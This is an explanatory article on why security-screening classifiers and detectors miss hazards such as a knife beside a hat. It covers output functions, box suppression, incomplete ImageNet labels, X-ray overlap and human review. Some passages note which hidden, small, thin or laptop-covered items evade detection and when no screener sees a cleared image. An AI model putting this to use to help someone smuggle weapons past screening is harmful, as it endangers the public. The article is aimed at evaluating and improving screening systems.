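# Hazards missed in images of several objects: classifier errors, abstention and human review in security screening

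## How image screening works and how a knife beside a hat can pass as safe

Image screening is the inspection of pictures for hazards, which are objects that must not pass a certain point, such as a gun in a cabin bag or a knife at a school entrance. At airports, officers called screeners inspect X-ray scans of luggage. Schools and other public buildings may use frames from security cameras instead. Software now does part of the search, and some of it can clear an image (let it through as harmless) before any person has seen it.

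Suppose a picture shows a knife beside a hat. The model can give only one label, and it gives "hat". Hats are on the list of harmless objects, so the system clears the picture. The label is correct and the software hasn't malfunctioned. The error is in treating the whole picture as harmless because it contains a harmless object.

Melbourne Law School's *Abu Ghraib and Witches* discusses a similar case, the well-known photograph of a hooded detainee under torture at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. Google's computer vision tool labelled the photograph "witch hat" and "costume accessory", and its separate check for violence also failed, rating violence as unlikely. The tool misread the main subject of the photograph, whereas a classifier that misses a knife beside a hat may be able to recognise the knife but not report it.

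### Scores, thresholds and three kinds of model

A classifier is a program that has learned from labelled pictures to sort new ones into classes, such as "knife", "hat" or "laptop". It computes a score for each class, usually between 0 and 1, and a higher score means stronger evidence for that class. A threshold is the score above which the system acts. If the threshold for "knife" is 0.5, a knife score of 0.6 raises an alarm and a score of 0.4 does not. People choose the threshold and can change it without retraining the model. A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of its answers at 0.9 are right.

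A single-label classifier gives each image only the class with the highest score. In the example, "knife" may well have scored second, but the system discards that result. A multi-label classifier scores each class separately, so it can report both a hat and a knife. A detector marks each object it finds with a box, a class and a score. Omnilert, which sells gun detection for cameras, describes the output as boxes around every detected item in a video frame, each with a label such as "handgun" or "backpack" and a confidence score.

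Research on baggage scans uses both classifiers and detectors. *Towards Automatic Threat Detection* (Akcay and Breckon, 2020), a survey of the field, lists a dataset of 10,137 X-ray images with six classes: firearm, firearm parts, camera, knife, ceramic knife and laptop. Cameras and laptops are ordinary travel items. If a bag contains a knife and a laptop, both labels are correct, but a model that must give only one may choose "laptop" and leave out the knife, as with the knife beside the hat.

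In *Knife and Threat Detectors*, Noever and Miller Noever (2020) describe a related difficulty with camera images. Nearly all their knife pictures also showed a hand, and a classifier trained on them tended to raise false alarms at hands. They therefore split "no threat" into two classes, one with a hand in the picture and one without, and reached more than 95% accuracy. They also trained a detector on 500 images in which they had outlined hands and knives separately. It could report both objects in the same picture, each with its own location and certainty, without a special class for hands without knives.

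What belongs on the harmless list depends on the site, and none of these models determines it. Noever and Miller Noever point out that any knife in an elementary school, outside the cafeteria, should count as a threat, while a knife in a kitchen or a craft workshop is alarming only if someone holds it in certain ways. A system that moves from one site to another therefore needs a new list.

### Four outcomes and what they cost

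Each decision to flag or clear an image has one of four outcomes. The names below follow *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019), which takes them from signal detection theory, the standard account of yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence.

| | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazard in the image** | hit | miss |
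| **No hazard in the image** | false alarm | correct rejection |

The detection rate is the share of images with a hazard that are flagged, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless images that are flagged. Neither rate means much alone because, as Sterchi and colleagues note, someone who flags every bag has a detection rate and a false alarm rate of 100%. Lowering the threshold for flagging an image raises both rates. Noever and Miller Noever describe an early knife-recognition program from 2011 that correctly classified 45% of the images with a knife and 84% of those without, so it missed more than half the knives and flagged about one in six harmless images.

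Human screeners also have a threshold for flagging a bag. Sterchi and colleagues analysed a simulated baggage task in which 31 certified screeners judged some images as usual and, when instructed, flagged bags more readily on others. Eye tracking indicated that the instruction changed how the screeners judged what they saw, not how well they searched.

The two errors differ in cost, and also in how soon anyone notices them. A false alarm at an airport comes to light once an officer has opened the bag and found nothing. It can be much worse elsewhere: TechRepublic's *Teen Handcuffed After AI Mistakes Doritos for Gun* reports on a camera system that took a crisp packet for a firearm. A miss makes no noise at all. At Proctor High School in Utica, New York, a student got a knife past a $3.7 million weapon scanner, and the miss became known because the knife then featured in an attack, as *Scanner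 Sees Guns, Misses Knives* recounts from BBC reporting. (That scanner works with radio sensors in pillars and takes no pictures, but a miss costs the same whatever the sensor.)

Prevalence, the share of all screened images that contain a hazard, makes these numbers harder to interpret. In an invented example, a system with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate screens a million bags, of which 100 hold a hazard. It flags 90 of the hazards and misses 10. It also flags 49,995 harmless bags, so only about one alarm in 560 is real. A system that cleared every bag would be right 99.99% of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore close to useless as a measure of screening, and a buyer needs separate detection and false alarm rates, along with a rough idea of the prevalence.

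When hazards are rare, people also become less inclined to flag anything. This is one reason many airports use threat image projection. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes how the machine inserts stored images of hazards into scans of real luggage, which gives screeners feedback they would rarely get from real hazards.

### Three situations that go by the name of ambiguity

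The hazardous knife and the harmless hat are both clearly visible in the picture, but it is hard to label because only one answer is allowed. Giunchiglia, Diao and Bagchi (2023) call this object ambiguity in *Incremental Image Labeling via Iterative Refinement*. They found it in ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, where one picture is labelled "oboe" although people chose "orchestral". Asking whether the picture contains a knife, rather than what it is a picture of, removes the ambiguity.

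If a bag holds both a gun and a knife, however, either label names a hazard and is enough to raise the alarm, so the measures above count a hit. The risk is then that the person who opens the scan or the bag finds the gun and stops looking before finding the knife. Researchers call this a subsequent search miss.

A single object can also be unclear. Giunchiglia and colleagues speak of visual ambiguity when people give the same thing different labels, such as "sports car" and "convertible". Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, set a stricter test, under which an image is truly ambiguous if even a perfectly trained expert would have to allow for more than one class because the image lacks the information needed to decide. *HumblePRM* (2026) is about getting vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, to hold back in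 doubtful situations. It narrows the definition to safety, counting an image as ambiguous if its plausible readings call for different responses, one of them unsafe, and no visible detail decides between them. Its example is pills that could be food supplements or illegal drugs.

A classifier's uncertainty is poor evidence that an image is ambiguous. Weiss and colleagues examined the 300 images, out of 10,000 handwritten digits, on which a standard classifier was least certain, and judged only 18 to be even potentially ambiguous. Some of the rest were not valid digits, and others were ordinary digits that the model handled badly. The crisp packet may well be another ordinary image that the model got wrong. This is the case if a person looking at the same frame would have recognised the packet.

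These problems have different remedies. A different kind of model can report the knife beside the hat, and more training data can help with objects that were rare in the original data. Neither can supply detail missing from the image, so when an object is unclear, somebody has to scan the bag again or open it.

### From scanner to hand search

An X-ray machine sends X-rays through a cabin bag and measures how much comes out on the other side. Dense objects absorb more. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that the machine turns the measurements into an image whose artificial colours show density and type of material, with black where nothing gets through. Bags have little predictable layout, so screeners have few expectations about where an object should be. A thin hat would hide very little in such an image, but a harmless laptop is a concern.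 Akcay and Breckon report that screeners detect markedly fewer threats when laptops stay in the bag.

The screener has a few seconds to decide whether the bag is harmless or needs a secondary search, typically a swab for traces of explosives and a hand search. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) defines a hand search as a manual check of the bag and its contents, thorough enough to "reasonably ensure" that it holds no prohibited articles. The regulation also requires staff to reject the bag or screen it again if the screener cannot tell whether it contains a prohibited article.

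HIAL's *What to expect when taking cabin baggage*, a Scottish airport operator's guide for passengers, says that a bag may be selected for a search because the X-ray operator believes it contains a prohibited or restricted item, or because it was chosen at random. *Your First Airport Security Experience*, from the Canadian screening authority CATSA, likewise lists alarms and random selection as reasons. Random selection deserves more attention than it gets, because it can lead to a search of a bag that raised no suspicion.

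The 2015 regulation let "auto clear software" analyse images in place of a screener, both for ordinary X-ray machines and for explosive detection systems (EDS), which raise an alarm when they detect explosive material. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) requires a screener to view every image from an ordinary X-ray machine. For EDS images, it allows either a screener or an automated prohibited items detection system (APIDS), which is software that finds guns, knives and similar items in the scan. A screener must resolve any alarm the software raises.

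Products for this second arrangement are only now becoming available. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) notes that many checkpoint machines still rely on the screener for the final decision, but newer EDS and APIDS can run fully automatically. On 28 July 2026, ECAC (2026), the European body that tests such equipment, listed APIDS software from two developers, SeeTrue and Smiths Detection. *Smiths Detection’s automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification* (Bielby, 2026) reports that the Smiths product is approved for alarm-only review, in which people see only the images that the machine has flagged.

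APIDS software raises alarms for prohibited items and does not have to name the main object in the bag, so a hat should not displace a knife in quite the way it does in the example. But a knife that scores below the threshold still raises no alarm, and under alarm-only review no screener looks at the image.

### Cameras instead of scanners

Camera-based detection works only on what is openly visible, so it misses a gun inside a backpack or a knife behind someone's body. SCW's *Knife in Hand Detection*, a vendor's page for a product still in internal testing, warns that the model fails when a body blocks the view of the object and that the person must be fairly close to the camera. The page also counts scabbards, chainsaws and axes as knives, which shows why it is important to check what a class name covers before relying on it.

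A bag passes the scanner once and waits for a decision, whereas a camera system that analyses ten frames a second checks 36,000 images an hour. Nearly all of them are harmless, so even a tiny false alarm rate per frame adds up over a school day. Staff can pull a suspicious bag aside, but a camera alert concerns a person who is walking about, and checking it may mean confronting them.

### Abstention and human review

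Abstention, in which the model declines to decide on an image, is one of two precautions that can keep a wrong answer from clearing a hazard. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a system that looks for cancer in ultrasound images. If the patient has a type of implant that was rare in the training data, the system could ask a human expert. If the image is not an ultrasound, the system should refuse to predict and raise an alert. But it must first detect such cases. When the researchers compared 16 methods for doing so, those best at detecting true ambiguity did worse on unfamiliar and invalid images, and vice versa. Abstention can also miss the knife beside the hat, because a high score for "hat" does not signal the uncertainty that would trigger it.

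The other precaution is human review. Sending an image or a bag to a person for a decision is called referral. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* proposes that software examine every X-ray image first, because it is fast at detecting common contraband, and that people then check a selection, because they are better at identifying rare and complicated items. If that selection includes only images that the software has flagged or classified with low confidence, it will leave out an image of a knife beside a hat that the software has confidently labelled "hat".

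## Choosing what the model reports: one label, several labels or located objects

In a picture of a knife beside a hat, the last step of the model's calculation determines whether the knife's score affects the result. Developers choose this step before training, and can have the model report one label, a separate answer for every class, a list of located objects, or only whether the image is dangerous.

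### One label per image

Before the last step, a classifier has a raw score for each class, also called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. A single-label classifier converts these raw scores with the softmax function. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, gives the formula:

softmax score of class k = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Here z₁ to zₙ are the raw scores of the n classes, and exp(z) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. The results are all positive and add up to 1.

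Suppose the only classes are "hat", with a raw score of 5, and "knife", with a raw score of 3. Since exp(5) is about 148.4 and exp(3) about 20.1, "hat" gets 148.4 / 168.5, or 0.88, and "knife" gets 0.12. The classifier reports "hat".

The knife's score of 0.12 is its share of a fixed total, so it doesn't measure the evidence for a knife on its own. If the hat were easier to recognise and had a raw score of 8, the knife's share would drop below 0.01, although nothing about the knife had changed. *Single-Label Multi-Class Image Classification by Deep Logistic Regression* (2018) describes this as competition between the classes, in which a rise in one necessarily lowers the others. That makes sense when exactly one class can be right, but a bag can contain both a knife and a hat.

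A buyer could keep such a model and look further down its ranking for other objects, but would need to know how many objects the bag holds. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) examined 315 models trained on ImageNet. For a picture with three valid labels, for example, they checked the model's three highest-ranked classes against those labels. They also pasted between two and nine cropped objects onto a black background, so that the surroundings gave no clue. The models could often recognise several objects at once, though some models did so much better than others. The researchers offer the method as a diagnostic tool, not for deployment. A low threshold for "knife" doesn't solve the problem either, because a threshold of 0.1 would catch the knife in the example but miss the same knife beside the more recognisable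 hat.

Another fix is to add the scores of related classes. Davis (2022) does this in *Confident AI* to turn an uncertain "Toyota sedan" into a more confident "car". If the picture also contained a gun with a raw score of 3, the gun and the knife would have a combined score of 0.21, and the hat would have 0.79. Adding scores helps when the evidence is spread over several hazard classes, but the hat's score still lowers the hazard total. Davis adds that such a sum is a usable probability only if the scores of all classes are well calibrated, which is hard to achieve.

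### Several labels per image

A multi-label classifier puts each raw score through the sigmoid function on its own. In the form given in *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024), this is:

sigmoid(z) = exp(z) / (1 + exp(z))

When each class has a separate output, a raw score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 3 becomes 0.95 and a score of 5 becomes 0.99. With the same raw scores as before, the model reports both the hat and the knife. If the hat's raw score rises to 8, the knife's score stays at 0.95. *SIDE* (2025) points out that such a model can also give every class a low score. Softmax scores must add up to 1, so a softmax model cannot do this.

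This only prevents one label's raw score from lowering another label's final score. A hat lying on top of the knife can still make the knife harder to recognise and lower its raw score, whichever function is applied afterwards.

A finished softmax model's raw scores can't simply be put through a sigmoid, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. Adding the same number to every score leaves the output unchanged, so training doesn't fix their overall level. For example, raw scores of 0 and −2 give the same softmax outputs as 5 and 3, namely 0.88 and 0.12. If the second score is the knife's, a sigmoid would turn it into 0.12 in the first case and 0.95 in the second.

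Retraining the model gives its scores a fixed threshold for deciding whether an object is present. *EUFCC-340K* (2024), a paper on tagging objects in museum and library collections, describes the usual method, binary cross-entropy, which compares each output with its own yes-or-no label. After this training, a raw score above 0 means that the object is more likely present than absent. The training images need labels that list everything that matters in them, but many collections have only one label per image, as the next section explains.

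*EUFCC-340K* also includes a softmax model trained on images with several tags. During training, the researchers picked one tag at random from each group, and the trained model ranks all tags by probability. A ranking may be good enough for a cataloguer, who can ignore poor suggestions, but it does not determine whether a knife is present.

### The rule for clearing an image

A screening system that scores each class separately should clear an image only if every hazard score is below its threshold. The separate scores are no use if the system acts only on the highest one. Under the threshold rule, scores for harmless classes don't affect the decision, so a knife score that reaches its threshold raises the alarm even if the hat scores 0.99.

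Each hazard can have its own threshold, perhaps a lower one for guns than for scissors. The system can still flag a bag when the model confuses one hazard with another, for example if a dagger scores low as "knife" but high as "scissors".

Checking for each class of hazard separately produces more false alarms. Suppose a system checks for 20 classes, and each check raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless bags. If the errors are independent, a harmless bag passes all 20 checks with a probability of 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82%, so about 18% of harmless bags raise at least one alarm.

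The errors probably aren't independent, since one odd piece of metal may resemble a knife, a pair of scissors and a multi-tool. The total would be 1% if all 20 classes raised their false alarms on the same bags, and 20% if no two classes ever did. Finding where a given system falls in that range requires testing it on harmless bags.

To keep the total at 5% with independent errors, each class could have a false alarm rate of only about 0.26%. This would require higher thresholds, so the model would miss more hazards. A buyer should therefore ask for the false alarm rate per bag, because a low rate per class can still add up to too many alarms at the checkpoint. Removing hazards that the site doesn't need to stop from the list would also help.

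### How a detector finds an object, and how it loses one

The same rule works for a detector, which scores boxes instead of the whole image. Hosang, Benenson and Schiele (2015), in *A convnet for non-maximum suppression*, describe most detectors of the time as proposing boxes, scoring them, and removing those that overlap. A detector can miss a knife at any of these steps.

**Proposing boxes.** *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) describes a design that later work on baggage scans often uses. It places preset boxes of three sizes and three shapes at every point of a grid, about 20,000 boxes for an image of 1,000 by 600 pixels. A small network estimates how likely each box is to contain any object of interest and adjusts the box's edges. The detector then discards boxes that largely overlap a higher-ranked one and passes on only the highest-ranked of the rest, for instance the top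 300, so later steps would never process a box around a knife if it ranked 301st.

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how much two boxes overlap, as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Faster R-CNN discards a proposal if its IoU with a higher-scoring one is above 0.7, whatever the boxes contain. A laptop's box would not cause a knife's box to be discarded, because a 20 by 5 cm box lying wholly inside a 35 by 25 cm box has an IoU of only 0.11 with it. But if a comb the size of the knife lies almost exactly over it, only one box may remain for the two objects.

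Long, thin objects also fit the preset boxes badly. Faster R-CNN's preset boxes are square or twice as long as they are wide. If an object's box is eight times as long as it is wide, its IoU with any of them is at most one third, so the detector must start from a poor fit and correct it. *Objects as Points* (2019) counted poor fits in COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes. It found that 170,220 of 860,001 objects, including 35% of the small ones, had no preset box in the detector RetinaNet with an IoU of at least 0.5.

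Results on baggage scans only partly fit this explanation. In *Operationalizing Convolutional Neural Network Architectures for Prohibited Object Detection in X-Ray Imagery*, Webb, Bhowmik and colleagues (2021) compared a detector that matches preset boxes to objects by fixed rules with one that learns the matching. They scored both by average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right, across all thresholds, into a score out of 100. The learned matching did slightly better (87.7 against 85.9), possibly because knives and scissors are slender and overlap other things. But with fixed matching, scissors scored 97.0 and straight knives 70.5 even though both are slender, so shape can't be the whole reason.

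For each proposed box, the detector computes a score for every class and adjusts the box again. Anything not on the list of classes counts as background. If the knife's score stays below the threshold in every box, the detector reports no knife.

When this step uses softmax, the classes again compete with each other, now within each box. *YOLOv3* (2018), which presents a widely used fast detector, replaced softmax with a separate output for each class, because softmax assumes that every box has exactly one class. Its example is a box that is both "woman" and "person". X-ray images superimpose the contents of a bag, as *DERA* (2026) notes, so a box around a knife will often include parts of other objects. A buyer should therefore ask which function a detector uses, since its output looks the same either way.

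A detector usually produces several boxes for the same object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the box with the highest score, deletes all others whose overlap with it (IoU) exceeds a threshold, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. Bodla, Singh and colleagues (2017) point out in *Soft-NMS* that this design misses a second object if its box overlaps the kept box by more than the threshold.

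The final removal of overlapping boxes normally runs separately for each class, so another knife's box can delete the knife's box, but the hat's cannot. If two knives each have a box of 20 by 5 cm and the boxes are offset by 1 cm along the short side, the IoU is 0.67, and at a commonly used threshold of 0.5 only one box remains. The system still raises the alarm, but the screener sees only one box and may miss the second knife (a subsequent search miss).

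### Which losses matter most

Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, traced each missed object to the step that lost it. They tested Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet on COCO with a score threshold of 0.3. The detectors missed 28.8% and 32.7% of the objects, for these reasons:

| What went wrong | Share of misses, Faster R-CNN | Share of misses, RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| No proposed box fitted the object | 20.0% | 5.9% |
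| The adjustment moved a good box off the object | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| The object scored as background | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| The object scored as another class | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| The removal of overlapping boxes deleted the good box | 7.1% | 6.6% |

The detector missed far more objects by scoring the contents of a correctly placed box as background than by removing overlapping boxes. Removing overlapping boxes caused only about one miss in 14, although it gets a lot of attention in research.

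These miss rates don't apply directly to screening. Miller and colleagues counted an object as found only if the class was right and the box had an IoU above 0.5 with the object. A screening system that labeled a knife "scissors" or drew its box badly would still flag it. About half of the misses involved neither error, or 14% of all objects for Faster R-CNN and 17% for RetinaNet. Those rates are still high, though both detectors are old and COCO contains many small objects.

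The causes of misses also vary with the setting. In pictures of objects turned to unusual angles, confusion with another class became the main cause, while in pictures from robots in underground tunnels, nearly all misses were objects scored as background. A supplier's analysis of errors on ordinary photographs may therefore be a poor guide to errors on images of bags.

In a more recent comparison for bags, Cani, Diou and colleagues (2025), in *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques*, tested ten detectors on six public collections of scans. One collection has images of knives and scissors sorted by how much other objects cover them. The average precision of YOLOv8, a later relative of YOLOv3, fell from 87.7 with little or no cover to 85.2 with heavy cover. That of Co-DETR, which uses the newer transformer design, fell from 93.3 to 92.1.

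Another collection separates images with one prohibited item, with several, and with deliberately hidden items. YOLOv8's average precision on these was 91.1, 91.4 and 79.7 respectively. Having several prohibited items made no real difference, but deliberate hiding lowered the score by more than 11 points. This is mildly encouraging for cases like the knife beside the hat, provided nobody has tried to hide the knife. The evidence is weaker than it seems, however, because average precision covers all thresholds and does not show how many bags with a hazard the system would clear at the threshold it uses.

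Cani and colleagues found that all the detectors did better on larger objects, and *DERA* reports that small and thin items remain particularly difficult. Three add-ons lowered YOLOv8's average score across the collections, even though they were made specifically for X-ray images. A supplier's claim that its model is designed for baggage therefore can't replace test results.

### Detectors that avoid deleting boxes

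*Learning non-maximum suppression* (2017) explains why no single threshold for the removal step suits every image. The detector must delete duplicate boxes for one object without deleting its neighbour's box, and these aims conflict in crowded scenes. Soft-NMS lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them. When Bodla and colleagues added it to Faster R-CNN, the share of COCO objects found among the 100 best boxes rose from 37.1% to 45.3%, averaged over lenient and strict standards of box placement. In their illustration, though, the score for the second of two horses drops from 0.8 to 0.4. A knife whose score dropped to 0.4 would raise no alarm at a threshold of 0.5, so the method helps only if the thresholds allow for the lowered scores.

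Newer detectors can skip the removal step, non-maximum suppression (NMS). *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) describes a model with two alternative outputs, one that works without NMS and reports at most 300 objects per image, and one that uses NMS and is typically slightly more accurate. Transformer detectors also work without NMS, although *CrowdQuery* (2025) notes that they have struggled in crowded scenes.

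*Order Matters* (2026) applied NMS to the output of several detectors on photographs of dense crowds. With an IoU threshold of 0.7, NMS removed correct detections of some people and lowered average precision by 0.1 to 0.3 points. Thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9 left more duplicates but typically raised average precision by 0.1 to 0.2 points. These differences are small compared with the 11 points lost to deliberate hiding in baggage scans, so they shouldn't decide a purchase.

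### An image without boxes

A detector has no output that means "safe". An image with no boxes means only that no hazard score exceeded the threshold. The bag may be harmless, or it may hold a knife that scored 0.29 against a threshold of 0.3, or one for which the detector never proposed a suitable box. Miller and colleagues write of detectors "silently" failing in such cases, because the output is the same as for a harmless bag.

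The bag may also hold a hazard that is missing from the list of classes. Training a detector only on guns and knives teaches it to ignore an axe as background. Boxes around harmless objects don't help it detect the axe.

The reassurance that a missing alarm gives depends on the detection rate. In the invented example of a million bags, one in 10,000 held a hazard before screening, and about one in 95,000 of the cleared bags still did. If the system cannot recognise a type of hazard, a cleared bag is as likely to contain it as an unscreened bag. A supplier should therefore give a detection rate for each type of hazard, and the software should record "no alarm" instead of "safe". Some researchers build separate monitors to predict when a detector has missed something. These monitors belong with the rules for referring an image.

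### A single verdict: dangerous or safe

A binary classifier reports one score for danger without naming objects. Noever and Miller Noever built one for knives, using 3,559 images with a knife and an equal number without a threat. Softmax makes the two classes compete, which does no harm here because an image either contains a hazard or does not. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* shows that softmax with two classes is the same as a sigmoid of the difference between their raw scores. With only two classes, "hat" is no longer a possible output, and false alarms no longer add up across 20 separate classes.

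The hat can still cause errors if nearly all the training images with hats were harmless, because the model may have learned to treat a hat as a sign of safety. A binary classifier is also harder to move between sites with different rules. If a new site allows scissors, an operator with a multi-label classifier can ignore the score for scissors, but the developers of a binary classifier have to relabel the images and retrain it.

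Whether a classifier's output is correct depends on what its developers meant by "dangerous". *UnsafeBench* (2024) tests classifiers that sort online images into safe and unsafe, and defines "unsafe" by a list of categories. Its examples of violence include gun violence and knife attacks. A classifier built to that definition could correctly pass a picture of a knife beside a hat, because the picture shows no attack. An operator who buys a ready-made "unsafe image" filter for a school entrance may find that it was not designed to flag weapons that nobody is using.

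### What speaks for each choice

A single-label classifier is reasonable when each image shows one object, for example after somebody has cropped it out. It needs only one label per training image. It is the wrong tool for clearing whole bags or camera frames, even if it is highly accurate on a test with one label per image.

Switching to a multi-label classifier is the smallest change that lets the system report the knife as well as the hat. It suits a developer who has complete lists of the objects in each image but no bounding boxes. The classifier's output does not show where the knife is or whether there is more than one.

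A detector is usually the best choice for baggage scans and camera footage because its boxes show the screener where to look. Training one is expensive because somebody has to draw boxes on the training images. Speed is rarely an obstacle at a checkpoint, where Webb and colleagues found that about 10 to 13 images a second was enough to keep up with a standard scanner belt. Speed matters more for cameras. On the graphics card that Cani and colleagues used, YOLOv8 took less than 10 milliseconds per image, while Co-DETR took 187 milliseconds, which is too slow for a camera that sends ten frames a second.

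A binary classifier makes sense where any alarm leads to the same full hand search, so the officer doesn't need to know what triggered it. It can also run alongside a detector, in a system that flags an image if either model does. If the detector missed 10% of hazards and the classifier 20%, and their errors were independent, the pair would miss only 2%. In practice, both may well miss the same hazard, such as a small knife under a laptop, and the pair will raise more false alarms than either alone. The operator has to test the two together on the same bags to find out whether the second model is worth having.

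## Training and test images that hold several objects

A model's ability to report a knife beside a hat also depends on how its training images are labeled. If the labels leave out the knife, a multi-label classifier or a detector can learn to ignore it, just as a single-label classifier does. If the test labels leave it out too, the test won't count the missed knife as an error.

### What one label per image teaches

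Training adjusts the model to bring its scores for a picture closer to the picture's label. For a softmax classifier, the label is 1 for the named class and 0 for every other class. The usual training method pushes each class's raw score in proportion to the class's label value minus its softmax score.

Suppose the picture from the previous section is labelled "hat". Its softmax scores are 0.88 for "hat" and 0.12 for "knife", so the push is +0.12 for the hat and −0.12 for the knife. This lowers the knife's score even though the knife is in plain view. A picture labelled "knife" has the opposite effect. After many pictures, the model gives higher scores to whichever object the labels usually name.

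Using the same labels for a multi-label classifier can make the problem worse. Binary cross-entropy treats a missing "knife" label as "no knife", so the push on the knife score is 0 minus its sigmoid. For the same raw score of 3, the push is −0.95, eight times as strong as with softmax. Developers who replace softmax also need to complete the labels, or at least mark unchecked classes as unknown so that training skips them. A detector also learns to treat a knife that nobody has boxed as background.

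### Counting the objects in ImageNet

An ImageNet label can omit objects in the photograph because of how the dataset was made. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2020) describes how ImageNet's creators collected more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They searched the web for the name of a class, showed the results to paid workers and asked which pictures contained that class. The workers were told to ignore other objects and did not know the other classes. In effect, the search term determined the label, so a photograph of a knife and a hat would have been labelled "hat" if a search for hats had found it.

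Tsipras and colleagues re-examined 10,000 of the 50,000 pictures in the validation set, which researchers use to test models. They collected possible labels from the predictions of ten models, then asked people to choose one label for each distinct object and identify the main object. More than a fifth of the pictures (2,156) contained objects from at least two classes.

In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) reviewed the labels for the whole ImageNet validation set. They kept the original label wherever six selected models all agreed with it. Five people judged each label proposed for the remaining 24,889 pictures. The final set has 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures. The researchers discarded the other 3,163, which had no valid label left. Anzaku and colleagues found that about 16% of the labelled pictures have more than one valid label. The share is about 48%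 in ImageNetV2, a 2019 test set that copied ImageNet's method.

The studies count slightly different things. Tsipras and colleagues treated "car" and "car wheel" as two objects, while the labels from Beyer and colleagues include synonyms such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Both relied on models to propose labels, so an object that no model suggested could go unlabeled. That is tolerable when counting everyday objects, but a screening test needs to include hazards that every model overlooks.

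A later review found that such lists can miss many valid labels. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues had five experts check all 676 apparent mistakes that a large model made on 20,000 validation pictures. An earlier team had checked these pictures for additional valid labels and found more than one valid label for roughly a fifth of them. In 221 cases the model gave an answer that no earlier model had given, and in 140 of these the experts accepted the answer or rejected the original label. After the full review, 298 of the 676 were not clear mistakes. About 40% of the remaining 378 were major, meaning obviously wrong to a person who knows the classes.

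Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, automatically sorted the errors of 962 models and found that missing labels explained up to 60% of a model's apparent errors. The accuracy scores in all these studies are out of date because much stronger models have appeared, but what the models learned from incomplete labels still matters to anyone training a new one.

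### How the models chose among the objects

The models that Tsipras and colleagues tested were about 10% less accurate on pictures with several objects than on those with one when only the original ImageNet label counted as correct. The gap almost vanished when the label of any object in the picture counted, so the models usually named something that was there. A screening system that does the same can still miss a hazard, because it may name a harmless object in the image, such as a hat.

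In 650 of the 2,156 pictures with several objects, most people picked a main object other than the one ImageNet's label named. The models still gave ImageNet's label for these pictures much more often than they would have by choosing among the objects at random. For example, pictures in the class "pickelhaube", a spiked military helmet, often show a soldier whose uniform is more prominent than the helmet, but the models answered "pickelhaube". Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the models had learned that uniforms often appear in pictures labelled "pickelhaube", but that these helmets don't often appear in pictures labelled as uniforms.

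Beyer and colleagues measured the same effect. Pictures of the class "desktop computer" usually show a monitor and a keyboard too. A program that picked one of the valid labels at random would have matched ImageNet's label 29.9% of the time. Two of the best models of 2020 matched it 71.1% of the time, which they could do only by learning which object the labels tended to name.

If most pictures of a knife and a hat are labeled "hat" in both the training set and the test set, a screening model that learns to ignore the knife will score higher, and the developer will mistake the higher score for progress.

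A model can also report an object that is absent because it often appears with other objects in the picture. In one picture that Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed, the model gave the label "desktop computer" to a desk with a mouse and a monitor but no computer. They attributed 13.8% of the remaining mistakes to such misleading associations.

Training models with more than one label per image may help them recognise several objects at once. Anzaku and colleagues ranked 315 models by how well they did this with pasted objects. The best model was only 14th by ordinary ImageNet accuracy, so a buyer who picked the model with the highest ImageNet accuracy would not get the one that is best with several objects. Four of the top ten belonged to a family called VOLO and ranked between 56th and 69th by ImageNet accuracy. VOLO's training uses separate labels for small patches of each picture, and the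 other models in the top ten also learned from more than one label per image. The models differ in many other ways too, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

### Why overlapping objects hide each other in X-ray images

In a photograph, a hat lying on a knife hides it completely. An X-ray beam passes through both, and the Beer–Lambert law describes how much of it comes out:

I = I₀ × exp(−μx)

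I₀ is the beam's intensity before it enters the object, I is its intensity after it leaves, and x is the object's thickness along the beam. The attenuation coefficient μ measures how strongly the material weakens the beam, and it depends on the material's density and atomic number and on the energy of the X-rays.

If the beam passes through two objects, their attenuations add up:

I = I₀ × exp(−(μ₁x₁ + μ₂x₂))

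This is the same as multiplying the shares that each object lets through. It makes no difference which object is on top. In an invented example, a knife lets through 20% of the beam, a hat 95% and a laptop 10%:

| Also in the beam | Intensity without the knife | Intensity with the knife | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 20% | 80 points |
| Hat | 95% | 19% | 76 points |
| Laptop | 10% | 2% | 8 points |

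The knife always removes four fifths of the beam that reaches it, but little of the beam reaches it behind a laptop. The resulting difference of 8 percentage points is about 20 levels on a scale of 256 grey levels, which image noise or the laptop's own battery and circuits can easily mask.

Most scanners estimate the type of material by measuring at more than one X-ray energy, and show it as colour. Colour is less useful where objects overlap, because it reflects the mixture of their materials. In *XSeg*, which introduces a new collection of baggage scans, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) identify this distortion as a main reason why models confuse overlapping items.

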